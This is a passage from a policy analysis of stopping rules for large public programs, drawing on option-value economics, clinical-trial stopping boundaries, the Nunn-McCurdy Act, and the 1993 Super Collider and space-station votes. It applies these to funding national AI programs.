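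Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this idea to a real public decision in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. After the 1973 oil embargo, American officials debated a crash program to make liquid fuel from coal. Estimates of the cost ran from $24 to $80 a barrel, and the three economists criticized the "Manhattan Project mentality" of treating the decision as all or nothing. Using data from 1980, they assumed that finding out the true cost would take $10 billion in subsidies. They calculated that the government should keep paying as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. At that price the industry would lose money and the government would never build it, but the subsidy would buy the chance to discover that the fuel was cheaper than expected. Weitzman and colleagues argue that the early spending should not be seen as waste, even if the news was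 bad and the government stopped.

The general result comes from Roberts and Weitzman. Let μ be the expected benefit of finishing, σ its standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is) and *C* the expected cost of finishing. The funder should continue as long as

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ],

where *Y* follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of *Y* that are at least μ. With no uncertainty, the condition reduces to the basic rule that μ must be at least *C*. As uncertainty grows, the funder should accept a lower μ. When σ is about 1.25 times *C*, the cutoff reaches zero. A program that needs $2 billion, with a standard deviation of $2.5 billion, would be worth continuing at almost any positive expected benefit. This assumes that the funder can stop at any moment and that uncertainty shrinks in step with the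 remaining cost. AI programs may break the second assumption badly, since a laboratory can spend most of its money before learning whether its largest model works.

Option value also gives managers a respectable argument for one more test, and they can keep repeating it unless someone checks the numbers. The first program has missed its milestone, and its chance of success, *p*, is 0.14. A second test of the same quality would be worth up to $0.43 billion, because a pass would raise *p* to 0.36 and justify finishing. If the program misses again, *p* falls to 0.06. A third test would then be worth nothing, because even a pass would raise *p* only to 0.17, below the threshold of 0.2. A waiver rule could require managers who ask for another test to show that a good result would change the decision.

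A recent lack of progress can be a poor guide to how much is left to gain. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the decision to stop a single AI run that costs something at every step should mostly depend on the run's headroom, meaning how much improvement is still possible. A rule that stops runs whenever improvement stalls will end some that have plenty of headroom, and a run with almost none should stop even if it has just improved. A national program is far messier than a single run, and nobody can measure its headroom directly. But the result still counts against using a criterion such as "no improvement for two quarters" on its own.

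### Adding possible harm

Let *q* be the chance that continuing the program causes some serious harm, and *H* the cost of that harm. The funder should now continue only if *pV* − *C* > *qH*. In the first example, *pV* − *C* is $4 billion after a passed milestone. If the harm would cost $1,000 billion, *q* must be below 0.4 percent to justify continuing.

Nobody can estimate *q* well enough to tell which side of that line a program is on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its model with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the figure used by the AI Futures Project, and again with 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Both figures describe AI development as a whole. If one national program accounted for a hundredth of the risk, its *q* would be 0.75 percent by the first figure and 0.25 percent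 by the second. The funder should stop the program if the first is right and continue it if the second is, and the laboratory's own results would not show which is right.

Experience also can't show whether *q*, the chance that a program causes an accident, is low enough, because a funder would need to see about 750 comparable programs finish without an accident to be 95 percent confident that *q* is below 0.4 percent. The cost of the harm, *H*, is just as uncertain, and if it were $10 trillion, the tolerable *q* would fall to 0.04 percent.

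*q* cannot be a trigger, because a trigger has to be something a measurer can observe on a particular day. The formula is still a useful guide to how cautious the observable criteria should be. But a funder who updates *p* after good results without also updating *q* will get the wrong answer. If the results raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, but the more capable model that produced them may also be more dangerous, so the actual *q* may have risen too.

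Late in a program, threats to stop it on safety grounds are more credible than threats to stop it for lack of progress. Spending the remaining $2 billion raises the tolerable *q* only from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, because the possible harm is much larger than the budget. A minister who would have been right to stop a dangerous program at the start will therefore usually be right to stop it near the end.

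When *q* is unknown, one option is to write a rule that works across a range of values. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a regulator who does not know how much safety research will reduce risk. The regulator sets a minimum for the research's productivity and looks for a rule that, at every value above that minimum, keeps risk under a ceiling and still meets a development deadline. A funder could similarly choose criteria that would be right even under a fairly pessimistic estimate of *q*. However, the paper assumes that the regulator commits to the rule and the laboratory follows it, so it does not address the difficulty with late threats.

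### How repeated reviews kill sound programs

Frequent reviews can keep a failing program from being funded for too long, but each one adds to the risk of stopping a sound program by mistake. Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades, because researchers want to look at a trial's results while patients are still joining it.

Medical researchers commonly accept that a treatment has an effect if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5 percent of the time. That figure applies to a single look at the data. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) lists the chance of a false alarm when researchers test repeatedly and stop at the first positive result. It is 8 percent with two looks, 14 percent with five and 25 percent with twenty. Five separate tests would give 23 percent, rather than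 14, because repeated looks at a trial include the patients from previous looks and so tend to agree. If an AI program's reviewers use new questions every time, its chance of a false alarm after five reviews may be closer to 23 percent.

The damage is much worse with a noisy milestone like the one in the first example, which 30 percent of sound programs miss. If any miss ends the program and the results are independent, two such milestones will kill 51 percent of sound programs and three will kill 66 percent. The basic rule would not stop a program that passes the first milestone and misses the second, because its *p* is still 0.36, well above the threshold. Reviewers should therefore combine the new result with the earlier ones before they apply the threshold.

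An early verdict can also discourage people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Wetterslev and colleagues give the example of cooling comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Four trials together suggested that cooling reduced deaths by 17 percent, but the result barely reached significance at the 5 percent level, and the trials included less than half the patients needed for a firm answer. For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling, and nobody ran another trial comparing it with no temperature control. When a later trial comparing two target temperatures was added to the evidence, a benefit of that size became unlikely.

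### What funders can borrow from clinical trials

Trial statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict standard every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a standard that starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their formula, in which the result, measured in standard errors, must exceed a constant divided by the square root of the amount of information collected. With a quarter of the data, the result must be twice as many standard errors as at the end.

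The French AKIKI trial, which compared two approaches to starting dialysis in intensive care, planned three looks at its data, with stricter thresholds for the earlier ones. Its protocol, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, replaced the usual 5 percent significance threshold with 0.15 percent after 90 deaths, 1.81 percent after 180 and 4.37 percent after 270. This kept the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent and raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560.

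Researchers use those boundaries to decide when the evidence of a difference is strong enough to stop. A kill criterion for poor progress is more like a futility rule, which ends a trial that is unlikely to succeed. *The short-term safety and efficacy of fluoxetine in depressed adolescents* describes a trial with such a rule. The researchers decided beforehand to stop halfway if the trial's conditional power, its chance of a positive result given the data so far, was 30 percent or less.

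Futility rules can end trials of useful treatments, though they do not make useless ones look effective. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations of experiments designed to detect a real difference 80 percent of the time. When experimenters peeked at the data and stopped for futility without correction, they detected the difference much less often. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries kept the rate close to 80 percent. With one early look, the largest sample needed grew from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the kind of stopping allowed.

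Some trials let researchers continue after crossing a futility boundary, much as a waiver does. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent* describes a malaria trial in western Kenya that researchers could stop halfway if the results looked poor, or continue for other reasons. They had set the test for success as if the futility boundary did not exist, so ignoring it could not raise the risk of a false success above the planned limit. A public funder has no such protection, because each time it ignores its own boundary, it gives the next laboratory a reason to expect the same treatment.

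The International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards for drug regulators and companies, endorsed the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* in June 2025. The draft calls for researchers to specify the number and timing of early looks at the data, and the rule for acting on them, before the trial begins. It generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if researchers depart from the rule, for example because a drug has an unexpected safety problem. Funders could similarly treat new information about safety as a better reason to depart from a stopping rule than a laboratory's request for more time.

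A ministry can copy the general shape of the boundaries by stopping early only for very bad results and asking more of the program as evidence builds up. It cannot copy them exactly, because a trial has hundreds of patients and a known statistical model, while an AI program may produce only a few important results. The ministry also does not need many reviews. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four possible stopping points would be almost as good as continuous review, and found that even one gave a tolerable approximation.

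A funder should accept many more false alarms in safety checks to avoid one disaster. In the example with possible harm, a false kill loses $4 billion of expected value, while a missed danger costs $1,000 billion, or 250 times as much. The funder can therefore check for danger often and correct for repeated checks only lightly, if at all. It can also limit the cost of a false alarm by having the first alarm start a termination review.

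For progress criteria, as in trials, early evidence is weak, which is a reason to wait, but by the time the evidence is strong there may be too little money left for a threat to stop the program to matter. The funder can ease this conflict by changing the order of spending. For example, if a program needs $0.3 billion for pilot models and $1.7 billion for one large training run, the main test can fall between the two. Reviewers will then have several pilot results to judge, and 85 percent of the money will still be unspent. The threshold at that point is 0.17, so a miss that lowers *p* to 0.14 still justifies stopping.

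This order is hard to keep when a program must buy its equipment first. In South Korea's frontier plan, most of the public money is for processors. If the government pays for them at the start, it will have little cash left to withhold. But processors that another project could use are not a sunk cost, so their value elsewhere belongs in *C*. A contract that lets the government reassign them after a missed milestone would keep the threat credible while they are still valuable.

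## How often have legal and contractual triggers ended public programs?

The longest record of a cost trigger with legal force comes from American weapons programs. Since 1982, the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the Department of Defense to report large cost overruns to Congress. Since 2009, it has also required the department to end programs with the worst overruns unless the secretary of defense certifies that they should continue, and most have continued.

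### How the Nunn-McCurdy Act works

The Nunn-McCurdy Act covers only programs above a threshold of $525 million for research or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). South Korea's frontier AI program would be large enough to qualify.

Before development starts, the department records a baseline, which includes the expected cost of each missile, ship or aircraft. It calculates this unit cost in two ways. One divides the whole cost of the program, including development, by the number of units, and the other divides only the cost of buying them. Every quarter, each military service compares its latest estimates with the baseline. If either unit cost has grown too much, the program is in breach:

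| | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | What the department must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15 percent | 30 percent | Notify Congress |
| Critical breach | 25 percent | 50 percent | Notify Congress, find the cause, and end the program unless the secretary certifies it |

Growth past either percentage in a table row triggers a breach. The department has 45 days from the end of the quarter to notify Congress. After a critical breach, the secretary must certify the program or end it within 60 days of the due date of a formal cost report, so the whole process can take about half a year.

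To certify a program, the secretary must tell Congress that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the need, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than those whose budgets will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control its costs. A certified program loses its most recent milestone approval, which is the department's permission to enter a stage such as full development. The department must restructure the program and approve it again before signing certain contracts.

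This rule has all seven parts of a complete kill criterion, and its default is termination. Its weak points are the decider and the waiver, because the secretary judges a program in his own department and can certify it any number of times. The five tests are also easier to pass than they look. A country may badly need a new missile even if this program is building it poorly, and a program that has received all the money for years seldom has a rival ready to replace it. None of the tests requires the benefit of finishing to exceed the remaining cost.

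### Breaches and terminations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) that 47 of the Defense Department's 134 major programs breached a cost threshold from 1997 to 2009. There were 74 breaches in all, 39 of them critical. The department declined to certify only two programs. One was a Navy missile defense system that had performed poorly. The other was the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, whose planners had counted on a commercial version to let them start production quickly, but the commercial business never appeared.

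Another five programs ended after a breach, including a new presidential helicopter, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The trigger therefore ended between two and seven of the 47 programs. A satellite system for detecting missile launches continued after four breaches, and the F-35 fighter continued after three.

Nearly all of that period came before termination became the default. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. The campaign group POGO says that four of the critical breaches led to termination. That would be one in six, compared with about one in twenty in GAO's count. The new default may have made some difference, but the two periods overlap, the numbers are small, and POGO wants Congress to tighten the law.

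Breaches have also become rarer. The Congressional Research Service reported that the department averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Perhaps the threat of termination made managers more careful, or led them to start with more honest estimates. But the law also leaves out some spending. Missile Defense Agency programs did not report breaches when GAO made its count, and the department now runs many projects on a faster track that may be exempt. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports planned investment of at least $49 billion in 23 of the costliest fast-track projects.

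One project on the faster track was a combat headset that Microsoft made for the Army. The Army bought almost 10,000 headsets that it is not issuing to soldiers. It has since approved transferring the contract to Anduril and moved some of the money to a successor with a new name. It is debatable whether this counts as ending a program. A kill criterion for an AI program should therefore specify whether a replacement project can take over the budget without a new decision.

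### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force is developing the Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. On 18 January 2024, it told Congress that the program was in critical breach, according to the Department of Defense. It initially put the overrun at 37 percent. By July the overrun had risen to 81 percent and the expected delay from two years to at least three, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* reported. William LaPlante, the department's head of acquisition, certified the program anyway.

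The new estimate was $140.9 billion, which implies the 2020 estimate was about $78 billion. Most of the growth came from the launch sites and control centers, not the missile, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. LaPlante said the department knew the costs but also had to consider the risk of letting its nuclear forces age. His argument was about the need for a missile, so he could have made it at almost any price.

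The department also withdrew the program's approval for full development (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the Air Force had to plan much of the work again. It had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found that many were too old or too expensive to upgrade, and in spring 2025 it decided to dig new ones. It plans to build 450 and may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The department had therefore certified its cost estimate as reasonable before it decided how to build the part of the program that had caused most of the overrun.

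In February 2026 the Air Force said it would finish restructuring the program and win a new approval by the end of the year, with the first missiles ready in the early 2030s (Air Force, *Delivering deterrence*). By July only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature, and its engineers had written about 18 percent of the software. GAO said it was still unclear whether the cost estimates from the 2024 review were reliable. New figures were not ready when Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* appeared. Wolfe's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* reported on 5 December 2026 that the approval was close. Nearly three years after the breach, the Air Force was still developing the missile without an approved baseline.

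LaPlante may still have been right, since any replacement for the Minuteman would have needed new silos if the old ones were beyond repair. But the review tested whether the country could do without the program, and once the answer was no, the size of the overrun hardly mattered. A minister in charge of a national AI program could easily give the same answer, because governments usually justify such programs by saying that the country cannot depend on foreign models.

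### What the trigger measures

Some breaches are false alarms that occur because a service buys fewer units, which spreads the development cost over fewer of them and raises the cost of each. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer. The unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent, even though the cost of the whole program fell by 36 percent. The Air Force's MH-139A helicopter went into critical breach in 2024 after a similar cut (Losey, 2024, *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach*). Two years later, the program was still running and the Air Force was receiving aircraft.

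Officials can use this excuse too freely. The department blamed the DDG-1000 destroyer program's breach on a cut from ten ships to three. Yet its own analysis also found that the program had relied on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start, and worries about cost were part of the reason for the cut. A ministry that lets officials explain away an AI program's missed threshold should expect both good and bad explanations.

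The measure also misses programs that are in trouble. When GAO applied the thresholds to research and development costs alone, which do not depend on how many units a service buys, it found that thirteen more programs would have breached them, nine critically. Applying the thresholds this way would give an earlier warning, and it would suit an AI program better because most of the program's spending comes before there is a product to count.

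Under current law, the warning often comes late. Nearly 40 percent of the breaches GAO counted came after the department decided to start production, and the share rose to more than half between 2012 and 2021. By then, so much money has been spent that finishing can be the right choice even for a program that should never have started. Some of the certifications that critics blame on timidity may therefore have been correct decisions about programs that had got into trouble years before anyone reported it.

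When a breach appears also depends on who estimates the costs. The department reported 11 breaches in 2001 and eight in 2009, unusually high numbers that each came in a new president's first year. Missing annual reports explain some of the bunching, but the department also told GAO that in 2001 new leaders had begun to budget for several programs using higher, independent estimates. The old estimates had probably been too low for some time, and were corrected only when officials with no stake in them took over. A government can get the same correction without waiting for an election if an office outside the program does the measuring from the start.

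### How a new baseline hides old growth

For the act's first two decades, the department could avoid a breach by revising the baseline, a practice called rebaselining. If a program's cost had risen by 20 percent, officials could adopt the new figure as the official estimate, which reset measured growth to zero. Congress responded in the defense act for 2006 by requiring that growth also be measured against the original baseline. The cost reports for 2005 were the first to use the new rule, and 13 of the 17 breaches in them were breaches of the original baseline. Much of the growth had happened earlier, but the revised baselines had hidden it.

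The department can still replace the original baseline after a critical breach. This makes sense because a program that has already overrun by 81 percent would otherwise be in permanent breach, and the trigger would provide no new information. But it also lets the programs with the worst overruns be measured against a higher baseline. If the Air Force sets Sentinel's new baseline at $141 billion and buys the same number of missiles, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

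Officials can move technical milestones in the same way. Sentinel's first flight was to be a launch from a silo in March 2028. The Air Force now plans to conduct five flights from an above-ground pad first, starting in 2027, and expects the first silo launch in the third quarter of fiscal year 2030. It says the pad flights let engineers learn sooner, which is a reasonable argument. But they also let the program report an early first flight while the silo launch is about two years late. GAO found that several other programs had postponed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates, and it doubted that those dates were realistic.

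AI programs are especially likely to need revised targets because advances in the field eventually make every target outdated. A funder can allow revisions and still keep an accurate record by publishing each result against both the original target and the current one.

### When the trigger comes ten years early

A breach can improve a program without ending it. Without the act, the Air Force might have reported its estimate of 37 percent cost growth for Sentinel and kept to its old plan. The review more than doubled that figure, traced the problem to the launch sites and withdrew approval to proceed. Members of Congress could then ask better questions, although they still had no firm price.

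The GPS program OCX is a less encouraging case. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 to build a new ground control system for the GPS satellites and was to deliver it in 2016, but the program went into breach that year, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The department certified it a few months later and extended the schedule by two years. The Space Force accepted the system in July 2025, then tested it with the satellites and the rest of the network and found problems serious enough to put existing GPS services at risk. The department canceled the program on 17 April 2026, after it had cost about $6.27 billion (Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control*, 2026).

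The reasoning behind the cancellation was close to the basic rule for stopping. Officials compared the work remaining on OCX with what the existing control system could already do, and concluded that more money for OCX was no longer the best way to improve GPS. In 2016 the secretary had to certify that there was no cheaper alternative to OCX. But OCX was so late that the Space Force spent ten years upgrading the old system, which improved enough to become a cheaper alternative.

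A funder can make its threat to end a program credible by creating an alternative. In a national AI program, this might mean paying a small team to adapt the best freely downloadable model to the government's needs. The team would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and reviewers could compare the main program with the team's work. The program's managers will object that the money would be better spent on their own work, and they will be right if the program succeeds.

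### NASA's stricter default

Congress gave NASA a tougher rule in 2005. If a major project's development cost grows by more than 30 percent, NASA must report the growth and, 18 months later, stop spending on the project except to close it down, unless Congress has passed a law to continue it. NASA's administrator cannot waive this rule, so legislators must act in public to keep the project going.

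The James Webb Space Telescope far exceeded the limit. By 2011, NASA's estimate of its total cost had risen from about $5 billion to $8.8 billion. Congress continued the project but capped its development cost at $8 billion. NASA exceeded the cap in 2018, and Congress raised it. So Congress twice lifted a default for this project that only a legislature could lift, although each time it explicitly decided how much more to pay.

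NASA launched the telescope in December 2021, and it has been a major scientific success. A strict rule applied in 2011 would have produced a false kill, at least if the test is whether the finished telescope was worth the remaining cost. One success doesn't show that Congress chose well in general, but it does show why a low termination rate is poor evidence on its own. The rate would be low if reviewers were too timid to stop bad programs, but also if most programs that reached a late review were worth finishing.

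### How research funders end projects

Weapons and telescopes are large, expensive objects, and public AI programs resemble research funding at least as much. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), run by the US Department of Commerce, paid companies to do risky research. Between 1990 and September 2004, ATP made 768 awards, and 77 of the projects ended early. It published the reasons as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of projects:

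| Reason for ending | Share of early endings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| The company's goals, owners or markets changed | 56 percent | 43 |
| Lack of technical progress | 14 percent | 11 |
| The project no longer met ATP's criteria | 12 percent | 9 |
| A key participant was in financial distress | 10 percent | 8 |
| The project succeeded early | 5 percent | 4 |
| Partners in a joint venture could not agree | 3 percent | 2 |

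One in ten ATP projects ended early, but that figure probably overstates the funder's willingness to stop projects. More than two-thirds of them ended because the companies changed direction, ran short of money or fell out with each other. ATP lists only 11 projects, about 1.4 percent of all awards, that ended because the research was not working. Some of those stopped at go/no-go points, where a project must show a result before it continues, and the participants themselves had recommended those points. Including the nine projects that no longer met ATP's criteria raises the share to 2.6 percent.

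Other American agencies give their staff more active control. DARPA, the defense research agency, divides many programs into phases and sets measurable go/no-go targets that a team must reach to enter the next phase. Unlike for ATP, there is no public tally of how many teams missed a target and received the money anyway, so DARPA's reputation for ruthlessness rests largely on accounts by people who have worked there. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied how program directors used milestones at ARPA-E, which funds energy research on a similar model. Directors there can respond to a missed milestone by rewriting the plan or ending the project. This flexibility is valuable because researchers often learn from a failed experiment how to design a better one. But it also makes a milestone much less like a kill criterion, because the person who judges the result can change the target.

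### Are small projects easier to stop?

The counts give limited support to the claim, common among people who run research agencies, that they can stop small projects but nobody could stop a flagship program. ATP ended about 1.4 percent of its projects for lack of technical progress. The Defense Department refused to certify two of its 134 major programs, or 1.5 percent. If the five unclear cases also resulted from breaches, the figure would be 5 percent, which is higher than ATP's rate even when that includes projects that no longer met its criteria. The comparison is rough because an ATP project lasted a few years, while a weapons program can last for decades and has many more chances to fail.

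The main difference is probably the length of the projects. A research award has an end date, so an official who loses faith in a project can let it run out and decline to fund another. Nobody records this as a termination or has to defend it. A large weapons program has no such date. The department expects to pay for it every year until it is complete, so an official who wants to stop it must propose ending it and win the argument.

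Officials also have fewer reasons to hesitate before ending a small project. When ATP ended an award, it could spend the money on another applicant with the same general purpose, and no secretary could plausibly have certified one company's research as essential to national security. The company often wanted to leave because it had other business. But a contractor whose main business is the program will fight to keep it, and so will legislators whose voters it employs.

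These differences suggest that the structure of an AI program matters more than its size. In SPRIND's staged contest, the jury never has to cut off a team's funding, because it runs out at the end of each stage. South Korea's frontier venture looks more like a weapons program, but the ministry could still give the data purchases, the pilot models and the final training run separate end dates, so that each would need a new decision to continue receiving money.

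Even in Sentinel, the Air Force dropped the plan to reuse the old silos once its engineers had shown that it would not work, and continued with the missile. It could drop that plan without anyone having to say that the country could do without the missile. If the department had set a condition for the silo plan in 2020, such as a survey of the silos before a fixed date, it might have made the same decision years earlier.

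## What decides whether politicians cancel big science?

Legislators can end a program without any trigger by leaving it out of the budget. On consecutive days in June 1993, the US House of Representatives voted on whether to end the country's two largest science projects this way. It kept NASA's space station by 216 votes to 215, then voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The cost-growth laws for weapons did not cover either project, and Congress had not yet written the one for NASA, so members could vote for any reason.

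### Two projects before the same Congress

American physicists proposed the collider in 1983. They hoped that smashing beams of protons together in a ring more than 50 miles around would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. Physics Today (1987) put the cost at $4.4 billion in 1987 dollars, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation. By 1993 the estimate with inflation had passed $11 billion, slightly more than double the earlier $5.3 billion.

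In *Federal Research*, his testimony for GAO, Rezendes (1993) explained where much of the increase came from. The Department of Energy had raised its estimate to $8.25 billion in January 1991 but had left out about $1.2 billion for particle detectors and other items. President Clinton's first budget then proposed extending construction by three years, which would reduce the yearly cost but add at least $1.6 billion to the total. More than a quarter of the growth since 1987 came from the government's plan to pay more slowly, and a kill criterion based on total cost would have counted that growth against the laboratory.

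The collider once had something close to a kill criterion. In 1989, after a newspaper reported technical problems that could raise the cost by 30 percent, a senior department official said the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993). The department then adopted the $8.25 billion estimate and continued the project. No rule required anyone to act when the estimate passed the official's limit.

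The space station's finances were worse. In 1984, NASA said the station would cost $8 billion in that year's dollars. By 1993, it expected to spend $30 billion on construction and another $60 billion on 30 years of operation (Smith 2002, *Space Stations*, Congressional Research Service). Congress had already provided $11.4 billion, most of which had paid for designing and redesigning the station, and NASA had not yet launched any part of it.

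| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Early official estimate | $5.3 billion, with inflation (1987) | $8 billion, in 1984 dollars |
| Estimate in 1993 | Over $11 billion | About $30 billion to build |
| Money already committed | About $2 billion, including Texas's share | $11.4 billion |
| Foreign contributions | $15 million received of $1.7 billion sought | $8 billion of hardware promised in 1988 |
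| Share of House votes in favor, 1992 | 44 percent | 57 percent |
| Share of House votes in favor, June 1993 | 35 percent | 50 percent |

The Senate voted to save the collider in September 1993, as it had the year before. In October the House rejected it again, by 282 votes to 143, and this time the decision held. According to GAO's *Federal Research*, the department expected in March 1994 to spend about $568 million on closing the project down, before settling a claim from Texas.

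### Testing the explanations

Cost growth alone cannot explain why the House treated the station and the collider differently, since the station had overrun by more and had more left to spend. Doubts about the science cannot explain it either. In 1991 the White House science office and a National Research Council board both concluded that materials research could not justify the station. Hardly anyone made a similar criticism of the collider's science. Even Sherwood Boehlert, the congressman who led the campaign against the collider, called it good science that the country could not afford.

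Budget politics hurt both the collider and the space station. A 1990 law had capped domestic spending, the country had been through a recession, and voters had just elected more than 110 new House members, many of whom had promised cuts. Between 1992 and 1993 the collider lost nine percentage points of support and the station lost seven. But the station already led by 13 points in 1992, compared with 15 in 1993, so most of the gap existed before the new members arrived.

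The newcomers did not decide the collider's fate. The historian Kevles points out in *Good-bye to the SSC*, his account of the project, that 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted in October opposed it, but longer-serving members also opposed it, by 200 votes to 111. The newcomers may well have mattered for the station, where one switched vote would have changed the result.

Many observers think the station did better because its contracts reached more districts. In *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, Handberg (2001) concluded that NASA had built national support partly by spreading contracts, while members of Congress saw the collider as a Texan project. The collider's managers had also tried to spread money by giving research grants to universities in about 30 states, but most of the large purchasing contracts went to only five states.

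A contract can win over a politician who opposed a project. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana at first opposed the collider, but he became its most important defender in the Senate after General Dynamics, a defense company, committed to making the magnets at a large factory in his state. Kevles adds that Johnston also grew fascinated by the physics, which may be partly why he defended the project.

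Local contracts do not always secure a politician's vote. California was home to two of the space station's three main contractors, which held more than $6 billion of work, yet 18 of the 51 Californians who voted wanted to end it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). One of them, Anthony Beilenson, said that many station workers lived in his district. Machay and Steinberg's *NASA Funding in Congress* (2020) studied five other House votes on space between 1991 and 2015 and found that local economic benefits can play an important role, particularly when a bill lacks bipartisan support. It also cites earlier research in which about a dozen Republicans who had backed the station under a Republican president turned against it under Clinton, while thirteen Democrats moved the other way, although these members' districts had presumably not changed much.

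The station's foreign partners also made it awkward to cancel. Japan, Canada and nine European countries had signed agreements in 1988 to build parts of it at their own expense. The collider had almost no foreign partners to offend. Riordan (2016), who wrote a history of the project with two colleagues, argues that this was because the Reagan administration wanted the collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, so other countries could join only as junior partners. In early 1993 the new energy secretary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. Clinton's advisers worried that the request would compete with others, such as aid for Russia, and he never sent the letter.

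Europe's Large Hadron Collider gives some support to Riordan's view. Its governing council would not approve full construction until outside countries had committed money, and by 1996 the project had backing from more than 20 nations. The cost estimate later rose by about half, from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but the project survived and found the Higgs boson. It may have survived for reasons other than foreign money, though. The council works largely by consensus, and the laboratory never had to defend its budget in a national legislature's annual vote. It also built the machine in an existing tunnel, with an experienced staff.

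The collider had better-organized opponents among scientists. Once the 1990 law capped spending, physicists in other fields feared that the collider would take their money. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told Congress that his field had produced far more useful technology for each dollar. He and others also disputed claims that accelerator research had made medical scanners possible. These witnesses gave Congress information that the collider's supporters had little reason to provide, though they also expected to gain from its defeat. The cancellation did not, however, increase funding for other areas of physics, according to *October 1993*, a history column of the American Physical Society.

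The White House also worked harder for the station than for the collider. Vice President Al Gore came to the Capitol on the day of the vote, and NASA's administrator said he had made more than 100 calls to undecided members in 36 hours. Accounts describe Clinton's effort for the collider as anywhere from moderate to almost nonexistent. In September, the White House announced a preliminary agreement to bring Russia into the station, too late to affect the June vote. The agreement may have helped the following year, when the station won by 123 votes. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) credits it, along with the redesign and cost-cutting.

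Kevles argues that the end of the Cold War mattered most. Congress had long paid for particle physics partly because it seemed connected to national security. Without a Soviet rival, the collider had to compete for money on ordinary political terms, while supporters of the station could still say that it kept America ahead in space.

The two projects differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The comparison is evidence against cost growth or scientific merit as the deciding factor. It also suggests that pressure to cut spending made both projects vulnerable but didn't determine which one would be cancelled. Contracts are probably the best single explanation for the station's lead, because other votes on space show a similar pattern. But the station survived by only one vote, so almost anything, including the phone calls, could have decided the outcome.

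Coming close to cancellation did little to control the station's costs. In 1993 NASA promised to build a redesigned station for $17.4 billion and to spend no more than $2.1 billion in any year. These figures were called caps, but they weren't legally binding. NASA broke the yearly limit in 1998, and by 2001 its construction estimate had reached at least $24.1 billion. NASA also described the station as a new program, though by its own account three-quarters of the design came from the old one. Its estimate for the new program left out the $11.4 billion already provided. Over five Congresses, members proposed ending the station in NASA funding bills 22 times and lost every time.

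### How programs collect defenders

Two economists had described these political incentives before either vote. *The technology pork barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six American attempts to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, NASA's communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites' benefits had outweighed their costs.

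One success in six is a poor record, but six large projects are too few to give a general failure rate, and private investors in risky technology also expect many losses. Those investors judge a project mostly by its likely profit. Cohen and Noll (1991), in *The politics of commercial R&D programs*, rightly note that a government should also count gains to customers and to other firms that copy the technology. But such gains are hard to measure, and defenders of a failing program can always claim they will be large.

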